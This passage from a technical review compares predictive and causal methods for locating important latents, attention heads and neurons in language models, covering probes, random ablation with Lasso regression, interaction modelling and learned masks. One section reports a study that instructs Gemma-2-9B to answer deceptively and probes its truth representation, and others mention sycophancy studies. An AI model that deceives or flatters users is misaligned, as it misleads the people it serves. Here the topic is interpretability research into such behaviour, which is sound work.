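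## Predictive rankings set against causal rankings

The hallucination studies selected neurons for how well they predicted, then tested whether changing them had any effect. A more direct comparison is to rank the same components twice, once by how well they predict and once by how strongly they affect the output, and then intervene on the top-ranked components from each list.

Amnesic probing is an early version of this idea. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, trace it to a 2021 paper by Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who removed information that a probe had found in a model's activations and measured how the model's behaviour changed. Elazar's team found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on that information. Later researchers added that the removal should be complete and leave unrelated information intact. Recent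 studies make the same comparison for individual latents and attention heads.

### Why recorded activations do not determine an effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask whether recorded activations can reveal the effect of an intervention at all. Let H be a model's activations on a prompt, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the correct answer, and Δ(H) the change that the intervention makes to the activations. Steering, for example, adds a fixed amount along a latent's direction. The gradient ∇F(H) lists how fast the output changes with each activation. Guo and colleagues define the intervention's attribution as

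E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)],

where E is the average over prompts. This is the effect the intervention would have if the output kept changing at its initial rate.

Suppose two neurons both have activation 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and the output is also 1 and then 3. The output might equal the first neuron's activation, x₁, or the second's, x₂. Both functions fit the recordings perfectly, as does x₁ + t(x₂ − x₁) for any number t. Raising the first neuron's activation by 1 while holding the second's fixed would raise the output by 1 if the output equals x₁, and leave it unchanged if it equals x₂. For the general formula, the output changes by 1 − t, which can be any number.

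Correlations, rank tests and Lasso coefficients depend only on the recordings, so they have the same values whichever function is correct. Guo and colleagues prove more generally that no statistic of the recorded activations and outputs can determine the size or even the sign of the effect of an intervention whose average edit moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary across the recorded prompts. The proof assumes that functions like the alternatives above are possible, so a researcher who could rule them out in advance might still identify the effect.

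With few prompts, most edits meet this condition. Guo and colleagues evaluated groups of at most eleven prompts with the same task, answer and length. Eleven prompts can differ in at most ten independent directions, whereas the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions at every token. In their groups, over 99.9% of the length of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts differed. More varied prompts would cover more directions, but would not separate two neurons that always have the same activation. A researcher with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt instead of inferring F from recordings.

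### Three sources of disagreement

A linear probe can also predict the effect of an intervention. The prediction is the probe's coefficient multiplied by the average change that the intervention makes to the probe's input. Guo and colleagues call this product the probe-implied change and split the difference between it and the attribution into three terms.

Let u be the average edit and g the average gradient. Let b be the slopes from a least-squares regression of the output on all the activations. Finally, let v be the change in all the activations that usually accompanies, on natural prompts, the change that the edit makes to the probe's input. This is the activation pattern of Haufe and colleagues, scaled to the size of the edit. The probe-implied change is vᵀb, and the attribution is uᵀg + e, where e is the covariance between edit and gradient across prompts. Subtracting gives

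vᵀ(b − g) + (v − u)ᵀg − e.

The Stein residual, vᵀ(b − g), arises when the output curves, so that the slope between prompts differs from the slope at each prompt. The omitted-variable term, (v − u)ᵀg, arises when the intervention does not change other activations that usually change along with the probe's input. The covariance e matters when an edit is largest on the prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. This can happen in ablation but not in steering, which makes the same edit on every prompt.

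For each term, Guo and colleagues give an example in which that term accounts for the whole gap. The last column gives the exact average effect of the full intervention in each example.

| Source of the gap | Activations | Output | Intervention | Probe | Attribution | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | Two identical neurons | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
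| Covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the third example, the probe gives the exact effect of the ablation because its slope is taken between 0 and 2, the same two points the ablation moves between. The attribution is twice the true effect. Attribution is reliable only when the output is close to linear over the range of the edit, so it also needs to be checked against real interventions.

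The result on recorded activations applies to any sparse classifier, but the three-term formula is exact only for least-squares probes. An L1 penalty would add shrinkage as another source of error.

### Tests on four pairs of model and autoencoder

Guo and colleagues tested the two kinds of prediction on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using a sparse autoencoder at one layer of each model. The eleven tasks covered factual recall, word puzzles, patterns in the prompt and arithmetic. The researchers selected latents on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. Most candidate latents came from FDFI, a feature-importance method that accounts for correlations between latents.

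For steering, the median attribution was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient, depending on the model. When the researchers steered in very small steps along the latents with the largest coefficients, the attribution was closer than the coefficient to the measured effect in all 380 cases, and the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution became less accurate with larger steps. It was off by more than half its own size in 4% to 24% of cases when the step equalled the latent's maximum activation, and in 39% to 74% of cases when the step was five times that large.

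Guo and colleagues also ablated single latents. Gradient predictions had the same sign as the measured effect in 91% to 97% of cases, and probe predictions did in 17% to 35%. The probe used only activations at the last token, so it predicted no change whenever the latent was inactive there, even though the ablation removed the latent from almost the whole prompt. Predictions of no change were counted as wrong, which helps explain why the probe scored below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing.

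Probes fitted to activations averaged over the prompt almost always predicted some change, but the predicted sign still differed from the attribution's for 16% to 54% of latents. Part of that disagreement may be sampling noise. In the steering analysis, the coefficient and the attribution both clearly differed from zero in 141 FDFI-selected cases, and they had opposite signs in only 27 of those. There is therefore stronger evidence that probes get the size of an effect wrong than that they get its direction wrong.

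To test whether this matters for selection, Guo and colleagues used each of six rules to choose up to ten latents per task. They then ablated each set on held-out prompts and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. The table compares the attribution rule with the other five over 28 combinations of model and task. The attribution rule's lead is given in standard deviations of the log-probability within a task.

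| Rule compared with attribution | Attribution's average lead | Combinations in which attribution led |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 0.95 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.93 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference of class averages | 0.72 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe coefficient | 1.06 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.49 | 23 of 28 |

The lead over FDFI could be due to the choice of tasks, since its confidence interval includes zero when the researchers resample the tasks, and FDFI did better on Gemma-2-2B. The comparison also favours attribution because the attribution rule maximised the estimated effect of the whole set, so it chose latents that push the output the same way. The other rules ignored the direction of each latent's effect, so the effects within their sets could cancel. None of the five was an L1-penalised classifier, so the comparison does not show how well a jointly fitted sparse set would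 do.

### A truth probe and an L1-penalised mask

Tiwari and colleagues tested an L1 penalty, and their results are more favourable to predictive selection. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, instructed it to answer deceptively, and recorded its layer 20 activations just before it answered "True" or "False". Their probe is a direction in these activations that separates true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations into 16,384 latents.

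The researchers ranked the latents by how closely their directions align with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" is to each latent's activation. The two rankings shared two of their top 16 latents and 22 of their top 200. This overlap of about 12% is far above chance, which would give 0.02 and 2.4 shared latents, but most of the latents that align best with the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

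Ablating 16 latents near the top of both the predictive and causal rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips did not come from garbled output. The gap was smaller when the researchers ranked latents on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, the shared latents flipped 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only latents flipped 8.5%.

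In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and the share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the flips did not make the model more honest. The shared latents affect the answer, but this does not show that they produce the deception.

The next comparison used 16 latents per set and averaged over five random seeds. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

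| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by an L1-penalised mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Ranking latents by gradient did no better than ranking them by alignment with the probe. The gradient measures only how sensitive the output is to a latent, and ablating an inactive latent changes nothing, however high that sensitivity is. Guo and colleagues' attribution avoids this problem by multiplying the gradient by the size of the edit.

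The mask also takes activation into account. Let fᵢ be the activation of latent i and cᵢ its alignment with the probe, so that the latent contributes fᵢcᵢ to the probe's output m. The mask gives each latent a weight aᵢ between 0 and 1, and the fit minimises

E[(m − Σᵢ aᵢfᵢcᵢ)²]/s² + 0.01 Σᵢ aᵢ,

where s is the standard deviation of m. Because the weights cannot be negative, the last term is an L1 penalty. Thirty latents ended with weights above 0.5, and the researchers ablated the top 16. Only three of these were among the 16 most aligned with the probe.

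A latent with an alignment of 0.9 that is never active ranks high by alignment but contributes nothing to the probe's output, so ablating it has no effect. A latent with an alignment of 0.2 and an activation of 50 contributes 10. The L1 penalty is the same for every unit of weight, so the fit keeps the latents whose contributions best reproduce the probe's output. Researchers usually rescale features before an L1 fit, but here large values are useful because ablating a strongly active latent removes a larger activation.

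This is evidence for sparse selection. Removing the probe's entire direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the answers, and the mask flipped nearly as many with 16 latents, although Tiwari and colleagues fitted it to the probe's output without using the model's answers or gradients. But the mask worked because the probe's direction affected the answers. If a probe detected information that the model does not use, a mask fitted to it would select the sources of that information instead. Tiwari and colleagues also did not test a simple ranking by average contribution, so the improvement may come from using activation size rather than from the penalty.

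A logistic-regression probe was left out because its most important latents depended on the strength of its penalty. As the penalty increased, the Jaccard index between its top 30 latents and those of the unpenalised probe fell from 0.62 to 0.43 and then to 0.07, while training accuracy stayed at 98% or more. A predictive ranking can therefore change almost completely with little loss of training accuracy.

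### Attention heads ranked by cell biology and brain recordings

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. Biologists have interpreted strong attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov ranked the model's 324 attention heads by how well their attention identifies known regulatory pairs, then switched heads off and measured how well the model's attention predicts which genes respond when experimenters suppress a given gene.

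The AUROC was 0.704 with all heads on. Switching off the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads did not change it significantly (it stayed between 0.701 and 0.704), but switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697 (p < 10⁻⁸). Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads have less causal effect than random ones.

The difference is tiny, and switching off 50 random heads had no significant effect. The way the outcome was measured may also explain the difference. The baseline of 0.704 is the score for attention in layer 13, which switching off later layers cannot affect. Accordingly, removing every head in layer 14, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the score at exactly 0.704, while removing the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Attention in late layers identifies regulatory pairs best, so many top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score, whereas random heads come from all layers. Interventions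 on the top-ranked heads also changed the model's final output 23 times as much as interventions on random heads, so the top-ranked heads may matter a good deal to the model, though not to this score.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?*, used human brain recordings to rank the heads of 17 language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. People and models completed abstract patterns such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. A head's brain score is high if patterns that produce similar outputs in the head also produce similar electrical responses in the brain. Its causal score estimates how much the head's normal output raises the probability of the correct answer when it is inserted into the model's run on a scrambled prompt.

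The brain scores and causal scores were almost unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.017 and a maximum of 0.077. When the researchers removed heads in order of causal score, accuracy fell by up to 43 percentage points more than with random removal, compared with at most 13 points more when they removed heads in order of brain score. But removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random ones in 15 of the 17 models, so the brain score carries some causal information. The brain score is a coarse measure, because eight patterns give only 28 pairs to compare, and noise in it would weaken its correlation with anything else.

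### Predictive selection as a shortlist

Predictive selection can be defended as only a way to find candidates for causal tests, and Guo and colleagues accept that discovery scores are useful for this. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that FDFI ranks first raises this only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranks 23rd raises it to 0.403. The ranking was poor, but the more influential latent was among the 39 candidates. In brain research, where interventions are rare and researchers cannot compute gradients, a predictive shortlist may be the best available guide to where to intervene.

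In a language model, a shortlist saves much less work, because one backward pass per prompt estimates the effects of all components. A shortlist can also leave out the components that matter. In Guo and colleagues' held-out test, the sets with the largest probe coefficients changed the output by only 0.001 to 0.028 standard deviations, depending on the model, while the sets chosen by attribution changed it by 0.31 to 2.2. Causal tests limited to the probe-selected sets would have found almost nothing. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), reports an attention head that measures of attention missed and only ablation revealed.

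Some researchers therefore run causal tests before using probes. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) screens attention heads by their estimated causal effect and tests the top 50 by intervention. It then uses linear probes to check what the causally important heads respond to, and discards those that respond only to vocabulary. Because the probes come last, a weak probe result cannot exclude a head from the causal tests.

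Testing components one at a time can also leave important ones off a causal shortlist. *Gotta Catch them all* describes three attention heads that can substitute for each other, so removing only one understates what the group does. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) takes the six neurons with the largest measured effects and, to avoid excluding neurons that are weak on their own, adds the next six by gradient estimate. It then ablates all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. This is practical only for very short lists, since 30 neurons have more than a billion subsets.

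## Randomised ablation followed by sparse regression

A researcher who cannot test every subset of a model's components can test a random sample of subsets. For each test, the researcher switches off the attention heads listed in a mask, runs the model on a fixed set of questions and records its accuracy. The results form a table with one row per mask and one column per head, and a Lasso fitted to this table estimates how much switching off each head changes accuracy. The L1 penalty is the same as in brain decoding, but the features are experimental settings instead of recordings of brain activity.

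Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, used this design to look for heads on which particular abilities depend, such as solving mathematical problems or writing code. Let Φᵢⱼ be 1 if mask i switches off head j and 0 otherwise, and let yᵢ be the accuracy with mask i. With M masks, the Lasso chooses the intercept β₀ and the coefficients xⱼ that minimise

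(1/2M) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ Φᵢⱼxⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |xⱼ|.

A negative coefficient xⱼ means that accuracy falls when head j is switched off. Bair and colleagues selected the five heads with the most negative coefficients, so this rule, rather than the L1 penalty, determined how many heads were selected. They then switched off all five together and tested the model on the full benchmarks.

### What random assignment changes

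Correlations between recorded activations make the Lasso's selections unreliable. In the ablation table, every entry is set independently at random, so the columns for two heads are independent even if the heads always have identical activations. A head also can't get a coefficient merely by helping the regression cancel noise, as channel 2 did in Haufe and colleagues' heartbeat example. Apart from chance correlations, a head's column predicts accuracy only if switching that head off changes accuracy.

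Because heads are switched off at random, each coefficient estimates a causal effect. With many masks and a negligible penalty, it approaches the average accuracy with the head off minus the average accuracy with the head on. This difference includes any effect the missing output has through later layers. It is also averaged over which other heads are off, so it can differ from the effect of switching off that head alone.

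Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, had earlier used random ablations with ordinary linear regression, without an L1 penalty, and tested whether the coefficients could predict the results of new ablations. In an image classifier with 22,720 filters, they switched off a random 5% of the filters at a time. The predicted and actual outputs had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up the effects of removing each filter alone. Averaging each filter's effect over random ablations of the other filters thus helped to predict joint removals, although more than half of the variance remained unexplained.

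The fit used 100,000 ablations, more than four per filter. Ordinary regression needs at least as many tests as components, because otherwise many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. An L1 penalty can reduce the number of tests needed if only a few components matter.

### How many masks the Lasso needs

In compressed sensing, recovering k important features out of N takes roughly k log(N/k) measurements, multiplied by a constant that depends on the design and the noise. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 32 attention heads, so N = 1,024. For k = 5, the formula gives 5 × ln(204.8), or about 27 measurements, before multiplying by the constant.

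Counting the possible sets of heads explains the logarithm. There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose five heads from 1,024. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of possibilities, so 44 answers are enough to identify one set. Doubling the number of heads adds only about five answers.

Bair and colleagues used 100 masks for mathematics in this model, about four times the 27 given by the formula. They present the theory as an informal motivation, and their design is far from ideal for it. A mask is most informative when it has a fair chance of including an important head, but a model with half its heads switched off would fail at everything. Each mask therefore switched off only 2% of the heads, about 20, which gave it roughly a 10% chance of including at least one of five given heads.

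At such low rates, choosing heads independently at random would leave some untested. If each of 100 masks had a 2% chance of switching off any given head, about 136 of the 1,024 heads (13%) would never be switched off. Bair and colleagues avoided this with balanced sampling, which switches off every head about equally often, in this case twice.

Testing each head twice still leaves accidental correlations. If two heads share one of their two masks, their columns have a correlation of 0.49, and each head shares a mask with about 39 others. If the masks are otherwise random, about one head in five also has the same two masks as some other head, and the regression cannot separate the effects of such a pair. The simple guarantee that the Lasso will find five true features requires all correlations to be below 0.11, so it does not apply here. However, these correlations differ from one set of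 masks to the next and shrink as the number of masks grows. With 300 masks at the same ablation rate, sharing one mask gives a correlation of only about 0.15.

### Results on six models

The main tests were GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent before ablation and how many percentage points it fell after Bair and colleagues switched off five selected heads. Standard deviations over three random seeds are in brackets. "Other tasks" is the average of four general benchmarks.

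| Model | Heads | GSM8K before | Fall | Fall on other tasks | MBPP before | Fall | Fall on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 78.5 | 40.6 (6.8) | 1.0 | 58.4 | 11.7 (3.8) | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 65.7 | 40.8 (6.5) | 1.3 | 46.2 | 10.4 (5.9) | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.9 | 22.8 (6.9) | 1.0 | 32.2 | 6.9 (1.1) | 1.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 45.8 | 23.3 (4.7) | 0.2 | 36.0 | 36.0 (0.0) | 2.2 |
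| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 82.6 | 60.5 (4.4) | 1.0 | 37.6 | 34.9 (4.1) | 3.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 63.5 | 31.7 (9.2) | 0.7 | 53.6 | 49.0 (4.3) | 1.8 |

Switching off five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only 6.0 points, so the selected heads matter much more than most. Switching off the heads selected on GSM8K also lowered the model's accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so they matter beyond GSM8K. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, doing the same lowered arithmetic accuracy by only 2 points, from 51.7% to 49.7%, so in that model the selected heads seem to serve some purpose other than arithmetic.

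The small drops in performance on other tasks are weaker evidence of specificity than they appear. All four general benchmarks are multiple choice, whereas GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write out a solution. Heads that help the model write long, coherent answers could therefore be mistaken for specialised ones. This cannot fully explain the mathematics result in Llama-3.1-8B, because the arithmetic test is also multiple choice.

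Bair and colleagues conclude that larger models localise abilities more strongly. This holds for the Llama models if the fall in GSM8K accuracy is measured in percentage points, but the smallest model had fewer points to lose. As a share of the original accuracy, the fall shrank with model size, from 69% in the 1B model to 62% in the 3B and 52% in the 8B. The Qwen models show no steady trend in either measure.

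The comparison with other search methods used Llama-3.1-8B. A greedy search switches off each head in turn, keeps off the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeats until five are off. A one-shot search tests each head once and takes the top five.

| Search method | Evaluations for GSM8K | Fall on GSM8K | Evaluations for MBPP | Fall on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | 55.4 | 5,120 | 20.0 |
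| One-shot | 1,024 | 47.9 | 1,024 | 17.0 |
| Lasso, independent masks | 200 | 39.5 | 200 | 9.4 |
| Lasso, balanced masks | 100 | 48.4 | 200 | 16.0 |

The run with balanced masks in this table was better than average. Over three seeds, the GSM8K score fell by an average of 40.6 points with 100 masks, 44.1 with 200 and 52.4 with 300.

The figure of 100 evaluations also excludes tuning. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at ablation rates of 1%, 2% and 5%, then keeping the combination whose selected heads do the most damage when ablated. If every combination uses new masks, the grid takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the one-shot search. The method therefore saves the most evaluations when the researcher already knows suitable settings or when the model has many more components.

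The method is better at finding damaging sets than at ranking heads. Measured against the one-shot ranking for GSM8K, it recovered on average 0.50 of the top two heads with 100 masks and 0.67 with 200 or 300, but only 0.20 to 0.27 of the top ten. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads, L16H21 and L15H13 (head 21 in layer 16 and head 13 in layer 15), account for most of the damage, so the order of the rest is largely noise. In one run with 100 masks, L16H21 came fourth, which counts as a miss for the top two but still puts it in the selected set. The methods agree better when a single head dominates. All four agreed on the top head for each of two other abilities in the study, swearing and rhyming.

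### Agreement with a known arithmetic circuit

Both of the important mathematics heads were already known. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, an earlier version of the model. They replaced the output of one component at a time with its output on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. L16H21 attends to the first number and L15H13 to the second, and each copies that information to the final position. A third head, L2H2, does the same for the operator.

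In the runs that Bair and colleagues list, the sparse regression selected L13H18, which belongs to the earlier circuit for multiplication, but not L2H2. Three of the five heads in the run with balanced masks were therefore in the known arithmetic circuits. These circuits contain 22 heads, so five heads chosen at random would include 0.1 of them on average. The agreement is good evidence that the method finds heads with a real function, since the earlier study used a different intervention, simpler prompts and another version of the model.

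The known circuit also explains why the selected heads are necessary for mathematics but not sufficient. When Bair and colleagues kept the task-specific heads and switched off most of the others, the model performed poorly. According to Nikankin and colleagues, the heads only deliver the numbers and the operator, and MLP neurons in the middle and late layers then produce the answer by combining many simple rules, such as raising the probability of every result between 150 and 180. A search restricted to attention heads cannot find those neurons, so it locates only part of the calculation.

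### Universal heads and format heads

Some heads affect almost every task. Switching off L1H29 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2%, reduced both coding scores to zero and lowered performance on the general benchmarks by 37.9 points. The model often repeated one sentence of its reasoning, or answered every MBPP task with the same function for testing prime numbers. Bair and colleagues call such heads universal and found them in all three Llama models and two of the Qwen models, always in the first two layers. "Universal" is a slight exaggeration, because switching off L1H29 hardly affected swearing or rhyming.

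The Lasso sometimes selects universal heads, which is correct because the target task depends on them. Bair and colleagues removed these heads from the lists before measuring specificity. This is partly why the losses on other tasks were small, so the small losses do not show that everything mathematics depends on is specific to mathematics.

A head can also be specific to a question format. Bair and colleagues applied the method to WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Llama-3.2-3B, switching off head L0H14 lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, which is close to chance. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test in a similar format, from 60.4% to 23.7%, while most other tasks barely changed. This suggests that the head matters for the question format rather than for storing hazardous knowledge. Random assignment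 shows that the head affects the score, but finding out why requires tests that share the format and differ in content.

### Redundant heads and the additivity assumption

The regression assumes additivity, meaning that the effect of switching off several heads together should be about the sum of their separate effects. Bair and colleagues treat any departure from this as noise. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) used 200 masks to rank 1,152 heads in a system of communicating models. It calls the additive model a ranking heuristic and does not assume that heads act independently.

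Suppose two heads, A and B, do the same job, so accuracy falls by 40 points if both are off and stays the same if only one is. Testing heads one at a time finds neither. Now let random masks switch off each head independently with probability p. Switching off A lowers accuracy by 40 points if B is also off, which happens with probability p, and has no effect otherwise. In a regression without a penalty, A and B therefore each have an expected coefficient of −40p.

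With p = 0.02, each coefficient is −0.8, and the additive model predicts a drop of 1.6 points when both heads are ablated, whereas the actual drop is 40. Most experiments would not detect even the smaller effect, because each mask has only a p² = 0.0004 chance of ablating both heads. With 100 masks per experiment, about 24 in 25 experiments would never ablate them together. A higher ablation rate helps, but it also damages the model more and makes each mask more likely to include a universal head.

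Redundancy is one of several ways two heads can interact. The table compares four of these interactions, with losses in percentage points. In each case, head B behaves like head A.

| Relation between A and B | Loss with A off | Loss with both off | Coefficient of A, p = 0.02 | Coefficient of A, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20 | 40 | −20 | −20 |
| Redundant | 0 | 40 | −0.8 | −20 |
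| Both needed | 40 | 40 | −39.2 | −20 |
| Opposed, so that they balance | 40 | 0 | −38.4 | 0 |

At a low ablation rate, the coefficients are close to the effects of removing each head alone. At a rate of one half, redundant heads get nonzero coefficients, but the coefficients no longer distinguish them from independent heads or from pairs in which both heads are needed.

The two arithmetic heads seem close to the "both needed" case. Switching off L15H13 alone apparently lowered the GSM8K score by 28.1 points, and the one-at-a-time searches ranked L16H21 even higher. If the effects were additive, switching off both should lower the score by at least 56 points, but it fell by about 35. This makes sense if a calculation needs both numbers, since losing the second does little further damage once the first is gone.

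GPT-2 small contains a well-studied case of redundancy. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads help write that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads take over, and their direct contribution to the answer rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

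Gong and colleagues find such backups by measuring each head's effect twice, in the intact model and with the primary heads removed, and ranking heads by how much the effect grows. In the example above, B's effect grows from zero to 40 points once A is off. On GPT-2's backup heads, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ordinary single ablation. The method needs only two tests per candidate head, but the researcher must already know the primary heads. A sparse regression could identify them, and the researcher could then search for backups using a second round of random masks that always keeps the primary heads off.

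Redundancy is more common in some models and behaviours than in others. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied conflicts between what a picture shows and what a model has learned to expect. In one vision-language model, removing a group of 21 heads changed the answer on many examples, and on 85.5% of those, removing any single head did not. In another model the share was 35.3%. Single removals did shift the margin between the two answers, by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so part of the apparent redundancy comes from looking only at the final answer. A regression on this margin could detect contributions that a regression on accuracy would miss. In the sycophancy study *Gotta Catch them all*, removing ten heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of removing each alone for one type of sycophancy, but 1.27 to 1.48 times for two others.

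### Modelling interactions with ProxySPEX

An additive regression could represent the redundant pair exactly if it had one more column, equal to 1 when A and B are both off. But 1,024 heads make 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, so a researcher can't just add a column for every combination. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduced ProxySPEX, which searches for the combinations that matter. It assumes that important interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a large set of features has a strong joint effect, its smaller subsets usually have effects too.

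ProxySPEX begins with random masks that switch off each feature half the time. It then fits gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree might split the masks by whether feature A is off, then split one of the resulting groups by whether feature B is off. These splits capture the interaction between A and B without a separate column for the pair. Finally, ProxySPEX converts the trees into a sum of terms, each for one set of features, and keeps the largest terms.

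A term equals +1 if an even number of its features are on and −1 if an odd number are. The redundant pair has terms for A, B and the pair, all of size 10, so it fits the hierarchy. The pair of opposed heads has only the joint term, so neither head gives the tree a useful first split. Butler and colleagues confirm in simulations that boosted trees do poorly on such non-hierarchical functions. They found strong hierarchies among words and image patches, but this does not show that attention heads interact in the same way.

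Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to heads in Llama-3.1-8B, using multiple-choice questions on American history. Within groups of three layers, they used ProxySPEX and the Lasso to choose which heads to remove while trying to preserve accuracy. The models pruned with ProxySPEX were consistently more accurate. Pruning removes many heads at once, so misjudging which ones are redundant can greatly reduce accuracy. Interactions, especially between heads in the same layer, accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

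Bair and colleagues argue that finding a few important heads does not require modelling interactions. In their comparison, five heads chosen by the Lasso with 300 masks lowered GSM8K accuracy by 41.1 points, and five chosen by ProxySPEX with 500 masks lowered it by 41.9. ProxySPEX had the advantage of searching only layers 14 to 16, which contain both important arithmetic heads, while the Lasso searched the whole model. But it had only a tenth of the 5,000 evaluations that Butler and colleagues used for each group of three layers. The main heads for this task also have large individual effects. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) found three heads in GPT-2's name-completion circuit that have almost no effect when tested singly but contribute in pairs, and an additive method could miss these.

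### What zeroing a head does to later layers

Bair and colleagues switched heads off by setting their outputs to zero, which can change the input to later layers even when it removes no information. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. The vector carries no information about the prompt, but later layers were trained with it present, so zeroing it gives them an input that never occurred in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) points out that zeroing an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers in this way. Replacing the head's output with its average would leave its contribution unchanged.

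Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish the loss of information from what they call spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they replace a component's output with whichever constant does the least damage. For the median component in the name-completion task, this optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zeroing the output and 33.0% as much as replacing it with its average. Most of the measured effect of zeroing a typical component was therefore not due to lost information.

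Zeroing a head can also hide its effect. A transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before producing its output. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division amplifies what remains, including other components' support for the correct answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) estimates that this rescaling may account for 30% of the compensation observed after removing a head. In one case, zeroing a head that supported the correct next token made the model favour that token more. A mask that zeroes 20 heads combines many such shifts, and the additive model treats their interactions as noise.

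The main mathematics result seems to depend little on whether head outputs are replaced with zeros or with averages. When Bair and colleagues ablated the top five GSM8K heads in Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with averages. On the arithmetic test, it fell by 60.2 points with zeros and 55.4 with averages.

The universal heads are more doubtful. One of them, L0H31, attends overwhelmingly to the start-of-text marker, and Bair and colleagues suggest it may help create an attention sink. A head that attends mostly to the same token on every prompt may add a nearly constant vector, and zeroing that vector could greatly harm the model's performance even if the head carries little information. Replacing the head's output with its average would test this directly.

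## Sparse masks learned inside the model

Bair and colleagues switched heads off at random, then used a Lasso to work out which ones mattered. A researcher can also search for the mask directly by attaching a gate, a number between 0 and 1, to every head, neuron or edge and running the model with the gates in place. Gradient descent is then used to close as many gates as possible while preserving the behaviour.

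### The gate objective

Let aⱼ be the output that component j computes in the gated model, and let bⱼ be a replacement value, such as the component's output on a different prompt. Later components receive

zⱼaⱼ + (1 − zⱼ)bⱼ,

so a gate of zⱼ = 1 leaves the component alone and a gate of 0 ablates it. The fit minimises

E[D(p, q)] + λ × (cost of open gates),

where p holds the full model's probabilities for the next token and q the gated model's. D measures how far apart they are. It is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 when p and q are identical.

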